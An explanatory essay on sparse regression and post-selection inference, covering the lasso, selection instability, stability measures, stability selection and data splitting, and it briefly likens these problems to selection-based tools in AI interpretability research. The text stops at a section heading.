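# Unstable variable selection, the validity of confidence intervals, and replicability audits of AI interpretability findings

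## Sparse regression, selected variables and what a confidence interval promises

Sparse regression methods explain or predict an outcome with a few variables chosen from a large pool of candidates. Geneticists use them to look for the few genes behind a trait, and economists use them to decide which background characteristics to control for. The analyst usually reports the chosen variables with confidence intervals, ranges meant to express how uncertain each estimated effect is. But a slightly different sample, or a different random split of the same sample, often leads to a different choice of variables, which raises the question of what the intervals still guarantee. The same question arises in research on the inner workings of AI systems, where investigators search through many candidates, such as the words of an input or the units of a network, and report a few as the explanation of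 what a model did.

### The linear model and the lasso

In a linear model the outcome Y is a weighted sum of p candidate variables plus random error:

Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₚXₚ + ε

Each coefficient β measures how much the outcome changes with one variable while the others stay fixed. When the sample has more observations than variables, ordinary least squares estimates the coefficients by minimising the sum of the squared differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The method fails when the number of variables p exceeds the number of observations n, as in a study of thousands of genes in a few hundred patients. There are then more unknowns than equations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Dezeure, Bühlmann and colleagues (2015) explain in their review *High-Dimensional Inference* that the true coefficients can still be recovered if most of them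 are zero and the candidate variables satisfy certain restrictions (roughly, that they do not overlap too much). The variables with nonzero true coefficients form the active set, S.

The most popular method for this setting is the lasso, short for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", which Robert Tibshirani introduced to statistics in 1996. In the form that Ritzwoller and Romano (2023), in *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, give it, the lasso picks the coefficients b that minimise

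(1/n) Σᵢ (Yᵢ − b₁Xᵢ₁ − … − bₚXᵢₚ)² + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

The left-hand term measures how badly the model fits. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the coefficients, and the analyst sets its weight with the tuning parameter λ.

A simple case shows why this penalty produces exact zeros. If the candidates are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the problem separates into one small problem per variable. Let z be the coefficient that least squares would give. The lasso then minimises (b − z)² + λ|b|. Moving b from zero a tiny distance δ towards z reduces the squared error by about 2|z|δ and increases the penalty by λδ. If 2|z| is smaller than λ, the penalty grows by more than the error falls, so b stays at exactly zero. Otherwise the solution is z pulled towards zero by λ/2. With λ = 1, a least-squares coefficient of 0.4 becomes 0 and one of 2 becomes 1.5. Ridge regression, an older method,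 penalises b² instead of |b|. The same move then adds only λδ² to the penalty, which is negligible next to the reduction in error. With λ = 1, 0.4 becomes 0.2 and 2 becomes 1, and no nonzero coefficient becomes exactly zero. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) explains the lasso's zeros geometrically. The lasso penalty confines the coefficients to a diamond-shaped region with its corners on the axes, and the best-fitting point in that region often lies at a corner, where some coefficients are zero.

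The variables that keep a non-zero coefficient form the selected set, Ŝ. A very large λ leaves it empty, and more variables enter as λ shrinks. Ŝ can differ a good deal from S. According to the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), the lasso tends to leave out variables with small but real effects and to choose wrongly when the candidates are correlated. It may still predict well, because a variable chosen in place of a correlated one predicts nearly as well. Kammer, Dunkler and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research*, list the opposite error, a high rate of false selections, among the method's known drawbacks. Dezeure and colleagues consider even the weaker condition that Ŝ contains all of S, known as screening, rather unrealistic in practice.

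In a vignette in *Classical Statistics and Statistical Learning in Imaging Neuroscience*, an investigator has brain scans of 1,200 people and runs a lasso to predict each person's age from the volume of grey matter at every point, or voxel, of the scan. The lasso keeps a few voxels, and the investigator wants to know which of them are statistically significant. The lasso output is of little help because the distribution of the estimates has a lump of probability at exactly zero, and Dezeure and colleagues caution that the usual resampling methods for measuring uncertainty are delicate to apply to it. The investigator could instead fit an ordinary regression with only the selected voxels and read the confidence intervals off the standard output. Whether that is legitimate depends on what a confidence interval guarantees.

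### Coverage, p-values and errors across many tests

Jerzy Neyman, who devised confidence intervals, defined them by their long-run behaviour. If researchers draw many samples and compute a 95% interval from each by a valid procedure, then on average 95% of the intervals contain the true value. This percentage is called the procedure's coverage. In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) repeat what Neyman insisted on, that coverage describes the long sequence of intervals and not any single one. An interval from 11.0 to 19.5 either contains the true effect or does not, and the 95% is how often the procedure produces intervals that contain it.

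A p-value is the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if a hypothesis, usually the null hypothesis that an effect is zero, and every other assumption of the analysis were true. When they are all true, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs in about 5% of samples, and one of 0.01 or less in about 1%. A p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A 95% confidence interval consists of the effect sizes that a test would not reject at the 5% level, so it excludes zero exactly when the p-value for "no effect" is below 0.05.

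An analyst who tests many variables has to decide which kind of error to limit. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses tested. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false, where the share counts as zero if nothing is reported. If one of twenty reported findings is false, a family-wise error has occurred, but the false share is only 5%.

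Suppose that five variables have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.60. The Bonferroni correction limits the FWER to 5% by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests, so it reports only the one variable with a p-value of at most 0.01. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the FDR instead. It sorts the p-values, compares them in order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, finds the last one at or below its threshold, and reports that variable and all those before it, which gives four variables here. According to *Bon-EV*, a paper on testing in genomics, the guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated. The longer list brings more false positives, and *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA* recommends the FDR especially for fields such as genetics and neuroimaging, where researchers can test the candidates more strictly afterwards.

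### Why an ordinary interval fails after selection

All these definitions assume that the analyst chose the question before looking at the data. The statistics notebook *Post-Model-Selection Inference* (2019) says that the standard calculations treat the model as if it had been "communicated to us by the angels". When the analyst uses the data to choose the model, the choice is as random as the data and is correlated with the results of any test on the same data.

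An example with pure noise shows how much damage this can do. There are 100 variables, none related to the outcome, and each estimated effect is an independent normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation 1. For a variable named in advance, the interval that runs 1.96 either side of the estimate contains the true effect, zero, in 95% of samples. But if we select the variable whose estimate is farthest from zero and report its ordinary 95% interval, that interval misses zero whenever at least one of the 100 estimates exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. All 100 stay within that limit in only 0.95^100 of samples, or about 0.6%, so the reported interval is wrong about 99% of the time.

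Each of the hundred intervals is valid on its own. In a typical sample about five of them miss zero, as a 95% procedure allows, and the selection rule picks one of those five. The 99% error rate is also the family-wise error rate of a hundred uncorrected tests, because reporting the most extreme result amounts to running all the tests and not reporting the others. The figure depends on the selection rule. An analyst who keeps the largest positive estimate, rather than the largest in absolute size, gets a wrong interval in about 92% of samples.

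Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated a version of this experiment with 2,000 datasets of 100 candidates each. In each dataset, they selected the candidate with the highest value and computed its ordinary 90% interval. When no candidate had a real effect, the interval contained the true value in 0.85% of the datasets. They then gave one candidate a real effect and left the other 99 at zero. Coverage rose to 77.9% when the effect was 3.5 standard deviations and to 88.8% when it was 7, close to the nominal 90%. A candidate with an effect that large is selected almost every time, so the selection is hardly random and the interval needs little correction.

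Averages like this can hide where the failures occur. In another simulation by Neufeld and colleagues, with a single real effect of 4 standard deviations, the ordinary 90% interval had 85.2% coverage overall, which does not look alarming. But coverage was 93.6% when the right candidate was selected and zero when a wrong one was. Analysts who pick a spurious variable most need a warning, and in this simulation they would never have got one from the interval.

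A real regression is messier than picking the largest value, because the variables overlap and the procedure keeps several at once, but the effect persists. David Freedman demonstrated it in 1983 with a table of random numbers that had 100 rows and 51 columns. *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010) explains that when there are about as many variables as data points, selection commonly turns up completely unrelated variables as highly "significant". The paper repeated the exercise with one column of outcomes and only 20 candidate variables, because fitting every possible model to a table of the original size would have taken too much computing. Even 20 candidates allow 1,048,576 different models, any of which somebody might have chosen after seeing the data.

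Selection can also change the quantity a confidence interval estimates. A variable's coefficient generally depends on which other variables are in the model, so its coefficient in the reduced model may differ from its coefficient in the full one. Kammer and colleagues treat the choice between these targets as part of defining coverage after selection.

### Three questions behind the word "reliable"

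Someone who asks whether a selected variable is reliable may be asking any of three questions. One is whether the confidence interval is valid, meaning that over repeated samples the procedure misses its target no more often than its stated error rate. In the noise example, the interval is not valid.

Another question is whether the finding is reproducible. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. A method that involves chance can easily meet this standard, since anyone who stores the random numbers can repeat the run exactly. Repeating the analysis on the same data with new random numbers is a more demanding test, and it is the one that matters for unstable selection.

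Ritzwoller and Romano used data from an experiment in Sierra Leone, in which Casey and colleagues had recorded 48 characteristics of 390 candidates for parliament. A lasso predicted each candidate's vote share in a poll of party officials, with λ set by cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the sample at random into parts (ten in this case), predicts each part from a model fitted to the others, and chooses the λ with the smallest average error. When Ritzwoller and Romano repeated the random division many times on the same data, a model with 14 characteristics and a model with none each had a probability above 0.2. Casey and colleagues had anticipated this problem and kept only characteristics that the lasso selected in more than 200 of 400 random divisions, a precaution that Ritzwoller and Romano describe as uncommon in applied economics.

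The remaining question is whether the finding is replicable, meaning that fresh data from the same source would lead to it again. The National Academies define replicability as consistent results across studies that each collect their own data, and say it may be a matter of degree rather than pass or fail.

A variable selection can be reproducible without its confidence interval being valid, and vice versa. Choosing the variable with the largest estimate among 100 noise variables involves no random numbers, so a rerun on the same data returns the same variable and interval, but the interval is wrong 99% of the time. A fresh sample would lead to the same choice about once in a hundred tries. Suppose instead that the analyst ignores the data, draws one of the 100 variables at random and computes its ordinary 95% interval. This interval is valid because the draw did not depend on the estimates,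 but a second draw would pick a different variable 99 times out of 100. This is not a realistic way to do research. The example shows only that an interval can have exactly its stated error rate even when a second analysis would probably examine a different variable.

### Explanations of neural networks as selections

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, turns an input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to explain this computation in terms people can follow. Several of their standard tools select a short list from a large pool of candidates, as the lasso does.

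A feature attribution assigns each part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, a score for how much it contributed to the model's output. The explanation shown to the reader is usually the few parts with the highest scores.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read out some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. They may train one for every layer or group of units, then report that the model represents the property where the probes read it best.

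A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of components, called latents, and expresses a model's activations at any moment as a combination of a few of them. To explain a behaviour, researchers search thousands of latents or more for the few that respond most strongly or matter most to the output, and name them based on the text that activates them.

A circuit is a small subgraph of the network (components and the connections between them) that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. Researchers typically find one by disabling or altering parts of the network, measuring how much the behaviour degrades, and keeping the parts with the largest effect.

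## Why the selected set changes and how the change is measured

The lasso decides whether to keep each variable by comparing a noisy estimate with a cut-off. Noise can easily reverse the decision when the estimate is near the cut-off, but rarely does when it is far away. This tendency of the selected set Ŝ to change is called selection instability. It is worst when candidate variables correlate strongly with each other, when real effects are about as large as the cut-off, when observations are few, and when the analyst sets the penalty by cross-validation.

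### Correlated variables

When two variables carry almost the same information, noise can determine which one is selected. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ both have mean zero and variance one, their correlation is 0.99, and the outcome is Y = X₁ + ε, where ε has standard deviation 1. X₂ has no effect of its own. The sample has 100 observations and λ = 1. Let z₁ and z₂ be the least-squares coefficients of X₁ and X₂ when each is the only variable in the model. Without noise, they would be 1 and 0.99.

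The variable with the larger z enters first. If that is X₁, the lasso shrinks its coefficient by λ/2, from 1 to 0.5. It then selects X₂ only if X₂'s association with the part of Y that X₁ leaves unexplained exceeds λ/2, or 0.5. That association is 0.99 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, so X₂ is excluded. If noise changes z₁ to 0.99 and z₂ to 1, the same calculation shows that the lasso selects X₂ and excludes X₁, the only variable with a real effect.

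Noise of this size is common, because the difference z₁ − z₂ varies between samples with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01/100), or about 0.014, which is larger than its true value of 0.01. The lasso therefore keeps X₁ alone in roughly 64% of samples, X₂ alone in about one in seven, and both in the rest. The mistake of keeping X₂ alone is hard to detect from predictive accuracy, because the best prediction from X₂ has a mean squared error of 1.02, compared with 1.00 for X₁.

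*Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) describes the same mechanism for larger groups of correlated variables. Once one member of a group enters the model, the others lose more of their correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome than competing variables outside the group do. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) points out that correlation causes instability in small problems too, although statisticians usually discuss it for data with more variables than observations. When variables outnumber observations, some correlation within the sample is unavoidable, even if the variables are independent in the population.

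### Weak effects and small samples

The lasso can also select an uncorrelated variable in one sample and drop it in another. With λ = 1, it keeps such a variable if its least-squares coefficient z exceeds 0.5 in absolute value. With 100 observations and the same error as before, z varies around the true coefficient with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lasso therefore selects a variable with a true coefficient of 0.8 about 99.9% of the time, and one with a true coefficient of 0.2 about 0.1% of the time. If the true coefficient is exactly 0.5, the chance is one half. If ten variables have true coefficients of 0.5, all 1,024 combinations of them are about equally likely, and the lasso will select the same combination in two samples only about once in a thousand tries.

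With smaller samples, selection is uncertain for a wider range of true coefficients. A variable with a true coefficient of 0.7 is selected 98% of the time with 100 observations, 92% with 50 and 84% with 25. Smaller samples also let in more noise variables. At least one of 20 noise variables clears the cut-off in about 22% of samples with 25 observations, but this almost never happens with 100. Schultheiss, Renaux and Bühlmann (2021), in *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference*, attribute the poor replicability of lasso selections to correlated variables and high noise.

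### A penalty chosen by cross-validation

These examples held λ fixed. In practice, analysts often choose it by cross-validation, which tends to select too many variables. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrated this with data on vitamin B2 production and the activity levels of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium. They shuffled the activity levels of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any relation between the shuffled genes and vitamin production. Cross-validation still chose a model containing 14 of the shuffled genes.

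Cross-validation also adds randomness. In the election data from Sierra Leone, the random division of the data alone switched the lasso between selecting 14 characteristics and selecting none. Ritzwoller and Romano traced the switch to the curve of prediction error against λ. They computed the curve for many random divisions and took percentiles of the error at each λ. The 5th-percentile curve was lowest near λ = 0.02, while the 95th-percentile curve kept falling up to the largest λ, at which no characteristic remains. Among the best values of λ, the errors differed by only about 0.0001, so the random division could easily determine which value had the lowest error.

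Ritzwoller and Romano then averaged the curves over more and more divisions, until a second run was unlikely to differ by more than a set tolerance. This took thousands of divisions for the best values of λ. Two independent runs of the whole procedure selected the same λ with probability 0.84 and the same 14 characteristics with probability 0.999. Their reanalysis used only the lasso, while Casey and colleagues had also included ridge-type penalties. The averaging makes the selection reproducible, but it is still unclear whether the selection is replicable, because every run used the same 390 candidates, and another 390 might lead to a different list.

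### Measuring the change

The simplest measure is a variable's selection frequency, the share of runs in which the procedure selects it. What it measures depends on what changes between runs. It measures reproducibility when the runs use random divisions of one data set, as in Casey and colleagues' analysis. *Utilizing stability criteria in choosing feature selection methods yields reproducible results* (2020) explains that an analyst would ideally measure replicability by drawing many new data sets from the same population. New data are rarely available, so researchers usually approximate them with random subsamples, or with bootstrap samples, which they draw from the original sample with replacement.

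Other measures describe the selected set as a whole. The Jaccard index of two sets is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. Suppose three runs select {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E}. The first two sets share two of four variables, so their index is 0.5. The other two pairs each have an index of 0.25, so the mean pairwise index is 0.33.

Raw overlap is misleading when set sizes differ. If one run selects 5 variables and another selects the same 5 plus 15 more, the Jaccard index is only 0.25, even though both runs agree on the first five. Large sets also overlap by chance. Two random selections of k variables from p candidates share k²/p variables on average, so a procedure that doesn't use the data can score well by selecting many variables. In the table below, which assumes 100 candidates, the first procedure's runs share eight times as many variables as expected by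 chance, yet it has the lowest Jaccard index.

| Procedure | Variables selected in each run | Shared by two runs | Jaccard index | Chance-corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the data | 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Selects at random | 50 | 25 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Selects at random | 80 | 64 | 0.67 | 0 |

The last column uses an index that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed after checking 15 existing measures against five desirable properties and finding none that had them all. For M runs that select k̄ of the p candidates on average, the index is

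Φ = 1 − [(1/p) Σⱼ sⱼ²] / [(k̄/p)(1 − k̄/p)], with sⱼ² = M/(M − 1) × fⱼ(1 − fⱼ)

where fⱼ is the selection frequency of variable j. The term sⱼ² is zero if every run agrees about the variable and largest if the runs split evenly. The denominator is the average of these terms to expect if each run picked its variables at random. Φ is therefore 1 when all runs select the same set and averages 0 under random selection. For the three sets above it is 0.32 if there were 10 candidates and 0.49 if there were 100, because the same overlap is harder to reach by chance in a larger pool.

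With two categories, selected and not selected, Φ equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement between raters. Nogueira and colleagues use its conventional benchmarks, which class values below 0.40 as poor and values above 0.75 as excellent. But Φ alone does not show how the runs differ. If half the runs on the election data had given the model with 14 characteristics and the other half had selected nothing, Φ would be 0.41, which counts as "intermediate to good".

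Φ also treats a swap between near-duplicate variables as a full disagreement, although an analyst may care only that at least one of them is selected each time. Other measures give credit for such swaps. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several of these on every possible pair of subsets of seven variables and found that they behaved very differently from a measure that gives no such credit. The one measure without a correction for chance also behaved differently from all the others.

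High stability does not mean that a selection is correct, since a rule that always picks the first ten columns of a table scores a perfect 1. Stability can still help in choosing λ. Nogueira and colleagues simulated 100 variables, 50 of them relevant and correlated at 0.8 with each other. When they chose λ for predictive fit alone, the final selection included 12 irrelevant variables and missed 38 relevant ones. When they also considered stability, it included no irrelevant variables and missed 39 relevant ones. The elastic net, which mixes the lasso and ridge penalties and tends to keep correlated variables together, did better on the same problem. Changing its settings raised its stability from 0.34 to 0.98 while its classification error stayed at 14%.

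### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann developed stability selection, a method that uses selection frequencies to choose variables. The analyst draws many random subsamples, each half the size of the full sample, and runs the lasso on each over a range of values of λ. The method keeps every variable whose selection frequency reaches a threshold π for at least one λ. About 100 subsamples are enough in practice, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that results vary little for thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. In the vitamin data, the first four variables the method chose were all among the six unshuffled genes. A variant that also randomly varied the penalty on each gene ranked all six above the shuffled genes.

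The method comes with a bound on the number V of noise variables that it selects:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here q is the average number of variables that the lasso selects on a subsample, counting every variable that enters anywhere in the range of λ. With p = 1,000 candidates, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the method selects at most 400/(0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5 noise variables on average. The family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false selection, cannot exceed this average. To guarantee a rate below 5% in this example, the analyst would have to reduce q to 6.

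Shah and Samworth (2011) give a proof in *Variable selection with error control* that explains the calculation for a fixed λ. They divide the sample at random into two halves and run the lasso on each. Under Meinshausen and Bühlmann's assumptions, the lasso selects a given noise variable on one half with probability at most q/p, or 0.02. The halves share no observations, so it selects that variable on both with probability at most 0.02², or 0.0004. Over many random divisions, a variable can reach a selection frequency of 0.9 only if the lasso selects it on both halves in at least 80% of them, because every other division contributes at most one selection out of two. For a noise variable, the expected proportion of divisions with selection on both halves is at most 0.0004, so by Markov's inequality this proportion reaches 0.8 with probability at most 0.0004/0.8 = 0.0005. Summed over 1,000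 candidates, this gives an expected number of noise variables reaching 0.9 of at most 0.5.

The step that limits each noise variable's selection probability to q/p needs two assumptions. The first, that the lasso does no worse than random guessing, is mild. The second is exchangeability, which means that swapping the labels of the noise variables does not change the probabilities of selecting them. This holds, for example, if the noise variables are independent of each other and of the active variables and all have the same distribution. It fails if one of them nearly duplicates an active variable, as X₂ did in the earlier example, because that variable is selected far more often than the other noise variables. Such near-duplicates are one of the main causes of instability, and the bound is least secure when they are present. Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge that exchangeability can't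 be guaranteed in real data, though the bound held up well in their numerical examples.

Shah and Samworth removed both assumptions by changing what counts as an error. Their version draws subsamples in pairs, where the two subsamples in a pair share no observations. It limits the number of selected variables that have a low selection probability, whether or not they are noise. Suppose that the lasso picks 50 of 1,000 variables on a half-sample, so the average selection probability is 5%, and that the threshold is 0.6. Among variables at or below that average, the paired method selects, on average, at most a quarter as many as a single run of the lasso on half the data. The guarantee holds for any number of pairs, even one, but it does not cover noise variables that the lasso selects often.

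Shah and Samworth also tightened the bound by assuming that the selection frequencies of rarely selected variables follow a distribution with a single peak and a smoothly falling tail, which allows a lower threshold for the same error limit. They tested this on the activity of 1,908 genes in 62 samples of cancerous and normal colon tissue, with q = 8 and a limit of 0.5 low-probability genes. With the original bound, the method selected 1.1 genes on average, and a classifier based on them was wrong about 22% of the time. With the tighter bound, it selected 5.1 genes, and the error fell to about 16%. Melikechi and Miller (2024), in *Integrated path stability selection*, still found existing bounds so loose that stability selection often selects very few variables. They instead average the frequencies over the range of λ rather than taking the maximum, which produces bounds that are orders of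 magnitude stronger.

### What a selection frequency does not measure

How often an inactive variable reaches a given selection frequency depends on the settings, so a frequency of 0.95 is not a p-value and is not necessarily strong statistical evidence. In the earlier example with 25 observations and uncorrelated variables, the lasso selects a given noise variable in about 1% of samples when λ = 1 and in about 62% when λ = 0.2. Selection frequency also depends on the size of the subsamples. As Shah and Samworth note, a frequency from half-samples estimates the probability of selection with half the data, which generally differs from the probability with all of it.

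A variable's selection frequency is not the probability that the variable is active. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* cites a result that Faletto and Bien proved in 2022 for two highly correlated, equally relevant variables and a third, less important one. As the sample grows, the selection frequency of each correlated variable tends to 0.5, while that of the third tends to 1. All three are active, but with a threshold of 0.9 stability selection would keep only the least important. *Cluster Stability Selection* calls this problem "vote-splitting".

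*P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* (2008) calls focusing on the most frequently selected variables an ad hoc way to judge relevance. Its method splits the data in half many times, each time selecting variables on one half and computing their p-values on the other, and then combines the results.

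## Intervals from a single data split: what stays valid when selection is unstable

The simplest way to keep selection from distorting the tests is to select variables on one part of the data and test them on the other. Larry Wasserman and Kathryn Roeder proposed a version of this for sparse regression, which *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression* takes as the starting point for its repeated splits. The single-split version has four steps:

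1. Divide the observations at random into a selection half and an inference half.
2. Run the lasso on the selection half, and choose λ with that half alone. The result is the selected set Ŝ.
3. Fit ordinary least squares on the inference half with only the variables in Ŝ, and compute the usual confidence intervals and p-values.
4. To limit the family-wise error rate, multiply each p-value by the number of variables in Ŝ. Variables outside Ŝ get a p-value of 1.

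If the lasso keeps eight of 1,000 candidate variables, the analyst corrects for eight tests instead of 1,000. The selected set Ŝ must contain fewer variables than the inference half has observations, because least squares fails otherwise.

### Why the interval is valid

The intervals from step 3 have their stated coverage no matter how unstable the lasso is, as long as their target is the submodel coefficient. This is a variable's coefficient in the best linear prediction of the outcome from the selected variables alone, over the whole population.

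To see why, suppose the observations are independent and the variables and outcome are jointly normal with mean zero. For any fixed list M of variables, the outcome equals the best linear prediction from M plus a leftover e. The leftover is uncorrelated with the variables in M, since otherwise different coefficients would predict better. Under joint normality, e is also independent of those variables and has constant variance.

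Now hold the selection half fixed. The lasso used nothing else, so Ŝ becomes a fixed list M. The inference half is independent of the selection half, so its distribution stays the same. The analyst is therefore in the same position as someone who wrote down M before collecting the inference half, and the textbook theory applies. If M contains a single variable X with submodel coefficient β^M, for example, the least-squares estimate is

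b = Σ XᵢYᵢ / Σ Xᵢ² = β^M + Σ Xᵢeᵢ / Σ Xᵢ²

where the sums run over the inference half. The last term is normal with mean zero for any given values of X, so the ordinary 95% interval contains β^M with probability 95%. The same argument works for longer lists.

The 95% coverage holds for every possible selection half, so it also holds on average among the analyses that select the same list, and among all analyses. Instability affects only the weights in the overall average. If the lasso selects {A} half of the time, {B} 30% of the time and {C, D} 20% of the time, the overall coverage is 0.5 × 95% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.2 × 95% = 95%.

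The argument uses no property of the lasso. Neufeld and colleagues prove the result for any selection rule, and note that the rule can even be an informal, unrecorded exploration of the selection half. Lin (2025), in *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, likewise proves a guarantee that holds uniformly over all selectors that use only the selection data. Without normality, the coverage is approximate, and the analyst may need standard errors that allow the variance of the leftover to change with the predictors.

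The two halves must be independent, so if a study measured each patient twice, both measurements must go into the same half. Splitting does not work for some problems. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of picking the highest of many candidates when there is only one observation for each. If the winner's observation is in the selection half, the inference half contains no information about that candidate.

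### The target depends on the selected set

The proof fixes the list and then defines the target from it, so a different list can mean a different target. Suppose X₁ is the floor area of a house and X₂ is its number of rooms, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. The price depends only on floor area, with Y = X₁ + ε, where ε has standard deviation 1, so the full-model coefficients are 1 for floor area and 0 for number of rooms.

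If the selection half keeps only X₂, the submodel coefficient of X₂ is 0.8, because houses with more rooms tend to be larger and so cost more. If the selection half keeps both variables, the coefficient of X₂ is 0, because an extra room adds nothing to the price of a house with the same floor area. The table shows the targets and typical intervals from an inference half of 100 houses.

| Variables selected | Coefficient of X₁ | Coefficient of X₂ | Typical 95% interval for X₂ |
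|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ only | 1 | none | none |
| X₂ only | none | 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.03 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1 | 0 | −0.33 to 0.33 |

Two analysts with different splits could publish the last two intervals, which do not overlap even though each contains its target. One describes how price differs between houses with different numbers of rooms, and the other describes the same difference among houses of equal size. A reader who takes both as estimates of "the effect of the number of rooms" would wrongly conclude that one analyst made a mistake.

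With a correlation of 0.99, the two targets for X₂ are even further apart, at 0.99 and 0. But the typical intervals would be 0.79 to 1.19 with X₂ alone and −1.39 to 1.39 with both variables. These intervals overlap, so a reader might never notice that they are for different quantities.

### Screening and claims about the full model

Schultheiss and colleagues note that researchers would usually prefer conclusions about the full-model coefficients, because these describe the true underlying model. The two kinds of coefficient are related by

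β_j^M = β_j + Σ β_k × w_jk

where the sum runs over the variables k left out of M, and w_jk is the weight of X_j in the best prediction of X_k from the variables in M. In the house example with X₂ alone, this is 0 + 1 × 0.8. The selected variable absorbs part of the effect of the omitted one.

Screening, the condition that Ŝ contains every active variable, removes this problem. Every omitted variable then has β_k = 0, so each submodel coefficient equals the full-model coefficient, and an interval valid for one is valid for the other. The sum can also vanish if the omitted active variables do not correlate with any selected variable, but an analyst with many overlapping candidates can rarely assume this. Lin states the guarantee for the full-model coefficient without mentioning screening in the theorem. The house example shows why the guarantee needs screening or a similar condition. If the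 selection half keeps only X₂, the interval centres on 0.8 and usually misses the full-model value of 0.

Screening depends on the selection step, so a better test on the inference half cannot correct for its failure. Suppose screening holds for 90% of selection halves. In those cases, the corrected tests reject a variable with no full-model effect at most 5% of the time. In the other 10% there is no such limit, so the family-wise error rate could be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

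Splitting makes screening harder because the lasso is fit to only half of the data. Suppose ten uncorrelated active variables each have a coefficient of 0.7, the errors have standard deviation 1, and λ = 1. The lasso keeps all ten about 79% of the time on 100 observations, but only about 44% of the time on a selection half of 50. Theorems that guarantee screening in large samples typically assume that no active variable has a very small coefficient, which excludes the weak effects that cause much of the instability. Lin, for instance, makes this assumption to verify screening for the lasso combined with stability selection.

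When screening fails, significance tests of the submodel coefficients also become less informative. Schultheiss and colleagues observe that each selected variable then generally picks up a little of the omitted variables' effects, so no submodel coefficient is exactly zero and a test of whether one is zero cannot produce a false positive. With enough houses, the number of rooms would be significant in every split that selected it alone, and this would be correct about the submodel. They therefore use the version of their method that does not require screening mainly for confidence intervals, which still show how large the coefficient is.

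### Weak effects and the impossibility results

A small omitted effect can invalidate an interval for another variable. Suppose an analyst always keeps X₁ and wants to estimate its full-model coefficient, which is 1. A second variable, X₂, has a correlation of 0.8 with X₁, and the analyst keeps X₂ only if its t-statistic exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. There are 100 observations, the error has standard deviation 1, and the analyst does not split the data.

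The standard error of X₂'s coefficient is 0.17. If the true coefficient is 0.33, about twice that, the analyst drops X₂ in about half of all samples. In those samples, the estimated coefficient of X₁ is too high by 0.8 × 0.33 = 0.27 on average, which is more than 2.5 times its standard error of 0.1. The ordinary 95% interval for X₁ then contains the true value of 1 only about a quarter of the time. Over all samples, its coverage is about 61%.

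The problem remains with more data. With 10,000 observations, every standard error is a tenth as large, so a coefficient of 0.033 for X₂ leads to the same 61%. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that selection stops mattering in large samples if the selection rule is consistent, meaning that its probability of finding the right model approaches 1 as the sample grows. That guarantee assumes fixed coefficients, and at any given sample size the rule still often misses coefficients that are small enough.

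Leeb and Pötscher (2006), in *Can One Estimate the Conditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove that an analyst cannot reliably learn from the data how the estimate behaves after selection and adjust the interval accordingly. The estimate's distribution depends on unknown coefficients, such as that of X₂ here. For any fixed set of coefficients, a suitable estimate of this distribution becomes accurate as the sample grows. But at every sample size, there are coefficients for which the estimated distribution is off by more than a fixed margin with a probability that does not shrink to zero. The result covers resampling methods such as the bootstrap. Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove the same for the distribution averaged over all selected models. For this averaged distribution, the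 worst-case probability of a large error tends to 1 for any estimate that is accurate at each fixed set of coefficients.

These theorems apply when the same data are used for selection and estimation, and error is measured from the full-model coefficient. Splitting avoids them partly by using separate data and partly by changing the target, so it does not recover the full-model coefficient. With 100 observations in each half, the split interval for X₁ contains the full-model coefficient of 1 about 61% of the time, as before. Coverage is 95% if the selection half kept X₂ and about 25% if it did not. The submodel coefficient is 1 in the first case and 1.27 in the second, and the interval covers it 95% of the time in both.

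Much of the harm in this example comes from the choice of target. Leeb, Pötscher and Ewald (2014), in *On Various Confidence Intervals Post-Model-Selection*, studied ordinary intervals computed on the same data as the selection, but judged them by whether they contained the submodel coefficient. Coverage differed only moderately from the stated level, in sharp contrast to the results for the true parameter. But changing the target doesn't help when an analyst reports the largest of 100 uncorrelated noise estimates. The submodel and full-model coefficients are then both zero, and the ordinary 95% interval misses zero 99% of the time. Splitting the data corrects this because the interval is computed on data that played no part in the selection.

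### Checking screening across several splits

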